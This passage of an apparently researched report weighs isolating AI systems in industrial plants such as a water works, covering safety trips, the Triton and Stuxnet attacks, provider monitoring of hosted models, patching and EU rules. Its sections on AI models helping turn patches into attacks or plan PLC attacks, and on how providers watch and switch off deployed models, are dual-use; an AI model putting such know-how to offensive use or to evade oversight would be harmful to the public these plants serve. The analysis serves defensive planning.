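The hard-wired trip's failure rate also depends on maintenance. A stuck float switch looks the same as a working one, so nobody learns of the fault until a test or an emergency. If the switch sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it is out of action for about half a year in every 50, which gives the 1 in 100 used above. If they test it only every five years, it is out of action about 5% of the time, and the plant can expect an overflow every 200 years. The tests matter more when AI runs the plant well, because the trip may then go a decade without being needed.

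### Triton

In 2017, attackers got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware that researchers call Triton. Earlier reports had identified the site as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex on the Red Sea, according to Hart Energy, an energy news outlet.

The Triton malware reached the controllers that were supposed to shut a refinery down in an emergency. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an attempt to disable the refinery's safety system by reprogramming these controllers. Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery's work involved sulfur, so a failure of the safety system could have been dangerous. In August 2017 a check on the controllers' code failed, and the safety system shut the plant down safely. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh,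 a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry.

Accounts differ on how much credit the safety system deserves. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* points out that the ten-year-old controller detected an anomaly and worked as designed, even after attackers breached it. Zetter attributes the shutdown to a flaw in the attackers' code. Both can be right, since the flaw may have caused the anomaly. But a plant can't count on attackers making mistakes, and without this flaw the safety system might have stayed compromised until a real emergency.

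Zetter presumes that the attackers planned to combine Triton with a second attack that would cause a chemical spill or something similar while the safety system was disabled. No second attack came, so this remains a guess.

The plant's safety system was separate but not independent. It was connected to the operations network, against best practice, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Staff had also left its controller's key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Mostia (2018) adds that engineers used the same terminals for the control and safety systems. He considered the attack serious but thought the press was exaggerating it to frighten people, since the plant had broken several basic rules of safety design.

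Mostia's objection is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that all safety instrumented systems are easy to attack. It is less reassuring in practice, because sharing terminals and leaving a key in the wrong position are ordinary shortcuts in plants. A relief valve avoids the first risk because it has no terminal. Attackers have also kept developing tools that threaten safety instrumented systems. Zetter told Congress that Pipedream, a set of attack tools discovered in 2022, could undermine safety systems and be adapted to any industrial plant.

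### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering is a method for deciding where such protections should go. Engineers assume that an attacker will get control of the digital equipment, work out the worst that could happen, and change the physical design to prevent it or reduce the harm. The Department of Energy wants engineering and cybersecurity teams to do this together, and it published a national strategy for the method in 2022. The strategy builds on work at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre.

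Cyber-informed engineering addresses security while a plant is being designed, when changing the size of a pipe or a pump is still cheap. Engineers usually add firewalls and passwords to a plant's computers after designing it. Cyber-informed engineering also suits AI well, because engineers can ask what the worst possible command would do without predicting why a model might give it.

Engineers at the water works might start with chlorine. Suppose the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and they want to keep the dose below 4 milligrams per litre whatever the software does. If the dosing pump can physically deliver no more than 3 kilograms of chlorine an hour, no command can raise the dose above 3 milligrams per litre, and the plant needs no sensor or trip to enforce that limit.

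At night, when the flow falls to 500 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could deliver an unsafe 6 milligrams per litre. A pump limited to 2 kilograms an hour would be safe at night but could deliver only 2 milligrams per litre during the day, which may be too little when the river is dirty. The engineers could solve this by installing two small pumps and wiring the second to run only when a flow switch detects enough water, but somebody would then have to test the switch.

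There is more public evidence of interest in the method than of its effects. MRO's *Security Track Day 1* (2026), slides from an American power-grid reliability organisation, says the method's community of practice has 350 members from 175 organisations. It also lists new tools, including a database of controls and material on analysing process hazards. The membership figures indicate how many people are learning the method, but not how many plants have changed their designs or whether those plants have had fewer accidents.

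### The American programme on analogue backups

The US Congress took an interest in older technology after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Ukrainian operators restored power fairly quickly by working equipment by hand. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources argued in its report on the *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018) that the attack could have been much worse, and noted that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

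The bill's sponsors, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch, called their idea a "retro" approach, according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018). The committee's version set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, which energy companies could choose to join. The laboratories would evaluate "analog and nondigital control systems", physical controls and other ways to isolate and defend the most critical control systems. The bill authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The programme became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill.

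Ukraine's experience only partly supports the senators' case. Manual controls did not prevent the blackout, but they helped end it within hours. This is better evidence for keeping manual controls for recovery, if staff still know how to use them, than for replacing digital controls with analogue ones.

Most of the programme's published results cover other topics. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, 20 categories of security weakness in control systems, a searchable guide to more than 75 standards, and a reference design for the electricity industry's control networks. In April 2022, MITRE added three entries based on the new categories to its public catalogue of weaknesses, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares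 Jointly-Developed Work* (2022).

None of the listed results is an evaluation of analogue or manual backups. The department's page describes the final report as "coming soon", although the Senate bill set a deadline of two years after the first money went out. An unpublished evaluation may exist, because the bill exempted information shared under the programme from public disclosure. But operators can't learn from the programme's published work how well an analogue backup performs or what it costs.

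The nuclear industry is shifting towards digital controls. Burnelis (2026), in *NN Asks*, describes moving from analogue equipment in the US Navy to a modern reactor's fully digital control room. He found the change "jarring" but values the amount of information digital systems provide. Commissioning an analogue plant meant disconnecting wires, injecting test signals and adjusting dials by hand. This work is slow, and a utility that adds analogue backups for safety has to pay people to keep doing it.

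### Where fixed limits fall short

A fixed trip guards only against a physical state that somebody foresaw. Honeywell describes each function of a safety instrumented system as a response to one specific hazard, so engineers must list the hazards before they can build the protections. A high-level switch, for example, does nothing about a tank that runs empty. An AI agent that tries new combinations of settings may also reach a dangerous state that no operator has produced and no engineer has listed. Cyber-informed engineering can make the list longer, but nobody can show that it is complete.

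Trips can also shut down a plant unnecessarily, which is expensive in a refinery because stopping and restarting can take a long time. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) discusses trips that wait before acting, so that a brief disturbance doesn't cause a shutdown. When setting the delay, engineers calculate the process safety time to check whether the trip can still act before the equipment fails.

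Suppose the storage tank has room for 50 cubic metres more when the water reaches the float switch, and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 10 cubic metres a minute. The tank will be full in five minutes. If the trip has a 30-second delay to rule out a wave and the pump takes a minute to stop, three and a half minutes remain. A tank with room for only 10 cubic metres would overflow before the pump stopped.

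Shutting down isn't always safe. Stopping the inlet pump protects the tank, but if the pump stays off, the town eventually runs out of water. A trip that stops only the chlorine pump prevents an overdose but lets water leave without disinfectant, so it should also stop the flow of water. An intruder who can't damage a plant may still be able to stop it by repeatedly pushing a reading over the limit.

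Safety controls have the most trouble catching harm that stays within permitted limits. An engineer can set an automatic shutdown for a dangerous speed, but not for a rotor that wears out in two years instead of five. Stuxnet's developers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment, and Langner thinks they designed the older version to stress the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps long after an attack had ended. The brief drops in speed also undid some of the enrichment, leaving Iran with less enriched uranium than it expected.

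A water works can suffer the same kind of harm without an attacker. If the AI system sets the coagulant dose 5% too low every day, no tank overflows and no limit is crossed, but the filters may clog sooner and more dirt may get through. A limit tight enough to catch a 5% error would stop the plant whenever the river water changed. It is better for someone to keep checking the results independently, by testing the treated water with an instrument the AI system can't reach and comparing the filters' condition with earlier years. These checks work over weeks rather than seconds, so they can supplement the float switch but not replace it.

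## What is lost when an AI system is cut off

Disconnecting an AI system shuts out the people who repair, monitor and improve it as well as attackers. Premise 4, that closing the paths removes more risk than it adds, therefore depends on how much a plant needs those people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want operators to be able to isolate vital systems, but their July 2026 guide lists three risks of doing so: missed security patches, less outside visibility into the systems, and greater danger from infected removable media. Operators have to account for these risks both during isolation and when they reconnect. For example, a waterworks that reconnects after six months immediately exposes all the flaws left unpatched in that time.

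The guide deals with control systems in general. AI makes some of these costs larger and adds others.

### Who watches the model

A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it. It can also run classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited uses in questions and answers, and update them when somebody finds a way around them. The company can't do any of this if the model runs inside an isolated plant.

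In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI kept the models in the cloud so that it could run and update its own safety checks and verify for itself that the department respects these limits. It refused to install models on edge devices (computers in the field) because someone might use them there for autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI staff with security clearances also oversee the work.

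The company considers this safer than relying mainly on written usage policies, as it says other laboratories have done. It had just reached a deal that its rival Anthropic could not, so it had an interest in praising its own safeguards. But the technical point is sound, because a provider can't check whether a customer follows the rules on a computer the provider can't see.

Anthropic described the opposite arrangement two months later. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, contending that it interfered in how the military could use its technology. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them, and that after deployment Anthropic has no visibility into them, can't technically control them and has no "kill switch". This helped Anthropic's case because a company can't interfere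 with models it can't reach.

A water plant might prefer Anthropic's arrangement. If the provider can't switch off the dosing model, an intruder who breaks into the provider can't either, and the plant keeps its model during a contract dispute. The plant also needs OpenAI's safeguards less, since they are mostly meant to stop the customer from misusing the model. The greater loss is the provider's role as a second observer, because a provider with hundreds of customers may notice a fault at one of them and warn the rest.

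The plant can replace part of this by recording all the model's inputs and outputs on a separate computer that the model can't alter. A data diode can then send copies of the log to outside specialists. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends similar monitoring of the isolated network, with an on-site logging server and automatic alerts if an outside connection reappears. K-water could compare the logs of its 44 plants to find a shared fault, but a town with a single waterworks has no other logs to compare. Monitoring works only if somebody runs it, and OpenAI had not done so in its July tests.

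### Robert Lee's case for visibility

Many plants record very little of what happens on their control networks. Robert Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that operators should fix this before they adopt AI. He writes that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery farms, wind farms and mines. Attackers have also begun to map control loops, copying configuration files and alarm data until they know a process well enough to disrupt it. A group that Dragos, Lee's company, calls KAMACITE spent months doing this across American infrastructure.

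His second reason applies even if nobody attacks the system. After an accident, staff need records to determine whether an intruder, a malfunction or human error caused it. An AI system that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause, which staff can't confirm or exclude without records.

Lee supports the argument with Dragos's figures, which show that companies with comprehensive visibility into their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* adds that 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong. In most of those cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

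Lee's commercial interest is plain in Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), where he recommends the company's monitoring product by name. The success story he told Congress, published in SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable*, also involves that product. A small electric utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, installed the product after a tip from the FBI, then found and removed an intrusion linked to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group.

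The five-day figure probably overstates the benefit. Companies that pay for full monitoring also tend to have more security staff and better plans, so monitoring can't account for the entire 37-day difference.

Evidence from other companies supports the same conclusion, though they also have a commercial interest in it. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders by Honeywell, which sells OT security products. Of the respondents, 88% called their OT security mature, but only 21% had a complete inventory of their equipment. Honeywell's commercial interest is unlikely to explain this gap, because both figures come from the respondents' own answers.

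Lee's argument is only a limited objection to isolation, because monitoring equipment inside a plant needs no outside connection if the plant has someone to watch it. Small utilities may have to buy that expertise from outside. The argument is still a reason to set up monitoring before disconnecting, since an operator that disconnects a network it can't monitor may leave an intruder's software running inside.

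### Flaws that stay unrepaired

AI has shortened the time defenders have to repair a flaw. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox web browser. An AI model that anyone can download turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Industrial equipment is also at risk. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude could help plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use.

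In June 2026 CISA gave US civilian agencies deadlines for fixing security flaws. According to CyberScoop, the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets, and agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA connected the order to AI, which has increased the number of known flaws and the speed at which attackers use them. The order doesn't bind utilities, but CISA urged everyone to do something similar.

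An isolated plant can't easily keep its software up to date. Suppose ten serious flaws a year turn up in the water works' software. If the plant is connected and repairs each one in three days, it has 30 flaw-days of exposure a year. If it is isolated and someone carries in updates every three months, each flaw waits an average of about 45 days, which makes 450 flaw-days. Isolation then reduces the risk from these flaws only if it keeps out more than 14 of every 15 attackers who could otherwise have reached them.

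But few connected plants fix flaws within three days. If the connected water works takes 30 days, its exposure rises to 300 flaw-days, and isolation has to keep out only a little over a third of the attackers to be the safer choice.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultant Patrick Miller, makes the practical case for this reply. Miller argues that operators of control systems have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, so they should reduce the number of devices an attacker can reach. Of CISA's four criteria, exposure is the only one an owner controls. Miller cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach online. He also cites a CISA alert from 30 November 2026, which found that new AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the flaws behind them. These faster attacks mainly threaten systems that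 the tools can reach.

Miller recommends a single, carefully managed entry point, which is much less restrictive than an air gap. For some flaws, though, an operator has no better option than blocking access. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Martin Lee of Cisco (2026) expects AI to keep finding flaws that are effectively impossible to patch. He recommends compensating for them with network barriers, which Cisco sells. Isolation doesn't deprive a plant of patches for these flaws, because none exist.

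An isolated plant misses software updates, which matters most against attackers like Stuxnet's, who can get their software carried in. Once inside, that software can exploit flaws the updates would have fixed. Isolation therefore keeps out many unskilled attackers but makes the work easier for the few very skilled ones, so it suits a small town's waterworks better than a uranium enrichment plant.

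### Older and weaker models

The strongest models run only on their providers' computers. An operator that wants a language model on its own computers usually has to choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the model's file for anyone to run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with publicly available hosted models on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A utility that won't use a Chinese model faces a longer lag, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

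Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points on its own index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for cybersecurity by the UK government's AI institute.

| Measurement | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days; American models, 177 days |
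| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| UK institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The gap in cybersecurity ability matters to a plant that wants to detect intruders with an on-site model, because the intruders may be using a better model.

These figures also describe the newest open-weight models, which an isolated plant won't always have. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published it on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the model hadn't changed. If the water works had installed it that day and kept it for a year, the model would have ended up 458 days behind. The plant's hardware can add to the delay. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less.

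Older models are good enough for many jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that hosted and open models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla favours open models, and its comparison is based on the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. An engineer who checks every answer might accept that rate, but it would be far too low for controlling a pump.

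For chemical dosing, the gap hardly matters, because narrow models like K-water's depend on a plant's own records rather than on general ability.

### Plants without a fence around them

A treatment plant fits on one site, but a grid, pipeline or water network may cover a whole region and needs communication to run. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that operators of such networks may not find it feasible to physically isolate every site completely. Isolation also interrupts automatic communication with other utilities and the dispatchers who schedule supply, so staff have to do some of this work by hand.

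Isolating an AI system can also keep it from coordinating equipment at different sites. Suppose a water utility has 12 pumping stations. A single model controlling the whole network needs a link to every station. Separate models at each station could run without those links, but none could slow its pumps in response to a nearly full reservoir across town.

The best reply is to isolate the network as a whole, so that the stations stay connected to one another and to the plant but not to the outside world. An operator that owns its cables can reserve separate fibres for vital systems. One that rents lines from a telephone company should, according to the guide, treat the company's network as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices rather than rely on encryption built into the control equipment. An operator that rents also needs a plan for losing the lines.

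This works, but it gives the operator a much longer boundary to guard. An intruder who gets into an unstaffed pumping station may reach the same network as one in the control room. Some systems need an outside connection to operate safely. The guide tells their operators to strengthen the boundary and be ready to rebuild vital systems quickly.

### Staff who have stopped practising

When a plant loses access to a hosted dosing model, its staff have to choose the doses themselves, and many plants may already be short of the manual skills that CISA fears AI will erode.

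*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. All the security chiefs who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office computers. About 38% thought they could continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and the other 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls.

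The practitioners who would have to do the work were less confident than the security chiefs. Of the 696 surveyed, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, while 34% said they were partly capable and 40% didn't know. Most (68%) said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe risk. The sample of security chiefs was smaller, so the contrast is only approximate. The question about manual operation concerned the loss of central control systems rather than AI, and the answers describe the skills plants have now, before AI takes over much of the work.

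Isolation is only one cause of this loss. A plant can also lose a hosted model while still connected, for example if the provider goes bankrupt. Robert Lee expects a correction in the AI market and asks operators whether they could still run their plants by hand or with older systems. An on-site model avoids the immediate loss, but if it fails while the plant is isolated, its supplier can't log in to repair it, and the staff may not have set a dose themselves for years.

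Regular practice is the obvious remedy. In the SANS survey, 27% of all respondents expected to restore their most critical facility within a day. The figure was 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included OT in their recovery plans. The organisations made these estimates themselves and did not have to prove them.

Everyone who might be on duty needs practice. A water works with five crews that holds four drills a year gives each crew less than one drill a year on average. The drills also carry some risk, because people adjust doses more slowly than the software does when the river changes. A plant could hold its first drills when the river is clear, but crews eventually have to practise with muddy water.

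### Which uses justify the cost

Premise 4 holds best for AI that changes settings in a dangerous process, such as chlorine dosing. A false command can hurt people before anyone outside the plant notices it, so blocking such commands is very valuable. Little is also lost by isolating such a system. A narrow dosing model runs on the plant's own computers and gains little from advances in language models, and local logs and hard-wired limits can replace much of the outside monitoring. Unrepaired flaws are still a real drawback, but few attackers can reach them.

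An AI agent that controls the same equipment is a harder case because it needs updates and monitoring more than a dosing model does, but an intruder could also do more with it. If a plant isn't willing to run an older agent without its provider's oversight, giving the agent no control over dangerous equipment would be safer than connecting it to the outside.

The case for isolation is weakest when an AI system only gives advice based on exported data, such as a hosted model that predicts when a pump will wear out. The plant can send readings over a one-way link, which cannot carry commands back, and have an engineer decide what to do with the advice. Cutting the link would stop anyone from stealing new readings in transit or from the provider, but the plant can already limit what could be stolen by exporting only what the model needs. The plant would also lose access to the strongest models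 and to specialists who might notice a failing pump before its own staff do.

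## What governments advise and require on isolation

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued the main international guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). They expected many AI systems to exchange data with a plant, and the guidance does not require an air gap. In July 2026, CISA and several of the same partners advised operators to build the ability to cut every outside connection and keep running. A plant can do both only if it can run without whatever its AI connection provides.

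### How the agencies would connect an AI system

CISA asks operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they turn to AI. For coagulant dosing, it might be enough to have a PLC set the dose in proportion to water flow and an operator adjust the ratio after a laboratory test. The plant would then have no AI connection to secure.

For plants that want AI, the agencies prefer designs without lasting inbound access. The plant can push data out, or an intermediate server (a broker) can pass data between the plant and the AI system. If data must cross into a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a holding area that staff can audit.

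This suits a hosted model that only advises. The agencies don't forbid a hosted model from setting doses, but an operator who lets one do so gives up the protection they recommend most clearly.

Operators also need to know before an emergency which of their products depend on an outside connection. CISA wants buyers to ask whether a product works without the vendor's cloud, find out where its AI models run, and keep the ability to turn off AI features. Vendors should tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

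The agencies advise operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. How much this would restrict a system like K-water's is unclear. Nobody can properly review 96 settings an hour, so the human might approve only unusually large changes. CISA similarly suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention when AI rewrites control logic.

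The agencies also advise that every process using AI have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation. They want operators to decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant switches to the fallback, and to include AI failures in their emergency procedures. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own observations. This part of the guidance does the most to prepare a plant for isolation, because the plant can use the same fallback whether the AI has failed or been disconnected.

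The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible but false information. This can happen on any computer, so the advice applies equally to a language model running inside an isolated plant.

The guidance is less helpful on AI that controls equipment. Its worked example is a system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and its monitoring advice also concerns predictive maintenance, with read-only access to plant data. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing rather than OT. An operator who wants a model to control a dosing pump will find sound principles in the document but few specific limits.

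### Separation, isolation and the five stages

*CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*, a July 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, covers control systems in general and has no separate advice on AI. It distinguishes isolation from physical separation, in which a control network shares no switches, routers, computers or other active equipment with other networks.

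A plant can be almost completely separated from other networks and still be unable to run in isolation. Suppose the example water works gives its control network its own cables and switches, but a server in the office still checks operators' passwords. When staff disconnect the office, the pumps keep running but nobody can log in to adjust them. The agencies list other services that cause such problems, including time signals, security certificates, backups and stored copies of equipment settings. An on-site AI system might need any of these, or might have to check its licence over the internet every week.

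The agencies call physical isolation of vital systems "the most effective form of protection". In announcing the guide, CISA (2026) similarly said that isolation remains the most "risk-effective" solution. Neither document includes measurements to support this, so it is a professional judgement, though it is plausible for attacks that need a live connection.

The guide's exception for dispersed sites also covers organisations whose core operations depend on internet-facing services. The agencies refer them to separate guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology*, for help strengthening the boundaries of systems that must stay connected. Other operators can also separate their systems gradually, but the agencies want their critical services to be able to run in isolation eventually.

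To show how a plant might disconnect, the guide gives an example plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control network.
2. Stop staff on the premises from logging in to it remotely.
3. Cut all connections between the control network and networks that aren't OT.
4. Cut the less important connections to other control networks, such as those of neighbouring grid operators.
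5. Isolate the control network and vital systems completely.

As a threat grows, the stages let a company reduce its exposure without giving up all its normal business at once. The agencies want operators to define in advance what triggers each stage. They recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal a shared dependency. They also recommend keeping a printed copy of the plan.

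A staged plan depends on some warning. If AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, as Siemens Energy's Leo Simonovich says, staff may not have time to work through five stages and wait for a manager's approval between them. A plant therefore needs someone on every shift who is allowed to go straight to complete isolation.

### Three months and 48 hours

The July guide asks operators to consider how they would manage in isolation for "an extended period" but doesn't say how long that is. In the original *CI Fortify*, published in October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate encourages operators to develop the ability to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. These are services that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. The Directorate doesn't explain why it chose three months.

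The agency warns that isolation "will break" business processes and that staff will most likely have to handle manually whatever used to pass automatically between networks. Operators may struggle at first, depending on their networks and staffing, and may have to let less important services degrade.

It also calls for operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely from tested, offline backups. One reason is that malicious software may already be inside the plant and act after it disconnects. Stuxnet is first in the document's list of past attacks on OT. Its sabotage needed no live connection, so being able to rebuild would help more against it than three months of isolation. For a plant with an on-site model, the backups should include the model's file, the software that runs it and a set of test readings with known acceptable doses. Without the test readings, staff could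 restore the model but couldn't tell whether it still behaves as it did.

In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, released *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the coalition cites a SANS finding relevant to the three-month target, that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

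The 48-hour SANS figure and the three-month Australian target measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the target is out of reach. SANS asked about running by hand without a central control system, whereas an isolated plant can keep its supervisory system, its PLCs and any AI inside the boundary. A plant could therefore meet the Australian target even if it failed the SANS test, and passing the test wouldn't show that it could last three months.

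SANS asked a more relevant question, and 38% of security chiefs said they could run indefinitely on isolated control systems. Few of the leaders surveyed could point to evidence, and Zorz reports that only 14% described routine technical testing. Only 58% of their tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident, required the plant managers and frontline staff who would have to keep the plant running to take part.

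SANS also asked what would happen if a plant's main automation supplier disappeared. Only 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would be down within a year. This comparison is also imperfect, because an isolated plant loses only its supplier's remote help. The answers also don't show how many plants would fail within the first three months.

Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack* that seven vendors, including Dragos, sponsored the survey behind some of these numbers, and that several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. These vendors benefit if operators feel unprepared. Still, an operator who doesn't know whether a plant could run by hand can find out by holding a drill, without buying anything.

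John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, raised a more basic objection. He told The IT Nerd that the recommendations in the coalition's report were good but 15 or 20 years late, and that some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. He thinks people often write such guidance without understanding what old plants look like. The July guide partly addresses his objection by accepting gradual progress and interim measures. It includes no cost estimate, which a small utility would want before starting.

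### The staged plan at the water works

The five stages apply to the example water works with either kind of model. In this example, the hosted model receives readings and returns doses over a standing connection through the office network, while the on-site model runs on a computer inside the control network.

| Stage | Hosted model | On-site model | What staff have to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
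| 1. No remote workers | Keeps dosing | Keeps dosing | Remote support, with phone calls and visits |
| 2. No remote logins on the premises | Keeps dosing | Keeps dosing | Office logins, by going to the control room |
| 3. No links to non-OT networks | Stops | Keeps dosing, without online updates or outside monitoring | Hosted: the doses. On-site: the monitoring |
| 4. Fewer links to other control networks | Already stopped | Keeps dosing, perhaps with less data | Automatic reports from neighbouring utilities |
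| 5. Complete isolation | Already stopped | Keeps dosing if it needs nothing from outside | Any remaining outside service |

The hosted model stops at stage 3, when the plant cuts the link to the office network. It would stop at stage 1 if the provider had set it up to enter doses through a remote worker's account, so it helps to check how the model connects before writing the plan.

When the PLC stops receiving new doses, it may keep using the last one. That could be dangerous in a storm, even if it would be harmless on a dry day, so engineers should program the PLC to detect the interruption and switch to a simple rule, such as a fixed ratio of coagulant to water. Operators can then correct the ratio using laboratory tests and a reference table.

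A model that sets a dose every minute makes about 130,000 decisions in 90 days. An operator who tests the water every half hour would make 4,320, or 16 in each eight-hour shift. If each test and adjustment took as long as it did at K-water before AI, the job could occupy one person on every shift. Testing less often would free up staff when the river is steady, but the plant would respond later when it changes.

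The plant can test its fallback at stage 2, before stage 3 begins. The hosted model is still running then, so operators can calculate their own doses alongside it for a day and compare. If the doses differ widely, they can look for the cause while the model and its provider are still available. Staff should also avoid making the cut during a storm unless the threat is urgent.

A data diode could reduce the loss by letting the hosted model keep receiving readings and calculating doses, which someone at the provider could phone through. An operator would have to treat each dose as advice from an outsider whose systems might be compromised. The plant also can't count this arrangement towards the three-month target, which is based on the plant managing without other networks.

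The on-site model keeps working through all five stages only if everything it needs is inside the boundary. A model on a server in the plant's office building stops working at stage 3, as the hosted model does, if that server belongs to the office network. K-water's planned language model will run at regional offices, so a plant could lose it at stage 3, 4 or 5, depending on how K-water classifies the connection. Since that model only explains decisions, printed manuals and a knowledgeable colleague could replace it. The control models would need a proper fallback if they turned out to run outside the plant.

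A fully isolated on-site model can also fail partway through the three months. The July guide warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for suppliers, repair specialists and consumables such as chemicals. Suppose that in the sixth week the water works can't get its usual coagulant and accepts a different product that wasn't in the model's training data. Staff would then have to switch to the fixed ratio and laboratory tests, as they would with a hosted model, but the switch would be unplanned.

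The example plan lacks a way to disconnect only the AI. If the provider of the hosted model reports a break-in, the water works has good reason to drop that link at once, but not yet to lock out its own remote staff. A separate switch for the AI connection, with its own trigger, would make this possible. Crews could also practise easily by turning off the AI for an afternoon without disturbing anything else.

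### Advice and law

Neither guide is legally binding. CISA describes everything in the December guidance as voluntary, and the Australian Signals Directorate explains that "must" in the July guide indicates best practice rather than a legal duty. A utility may still have obligations under its own country's rules, as operators of American nuclear plants do.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging, enable people to oversee and stop the systems, and make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways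 to achieve robustness, but it doesn't require an air gap or set a period for which a plant must run alone.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new date for AI in critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

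One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "robust" means for a dosing pump.

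The amendment also clarified what counts as a safety component. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation" does not have a safety function.

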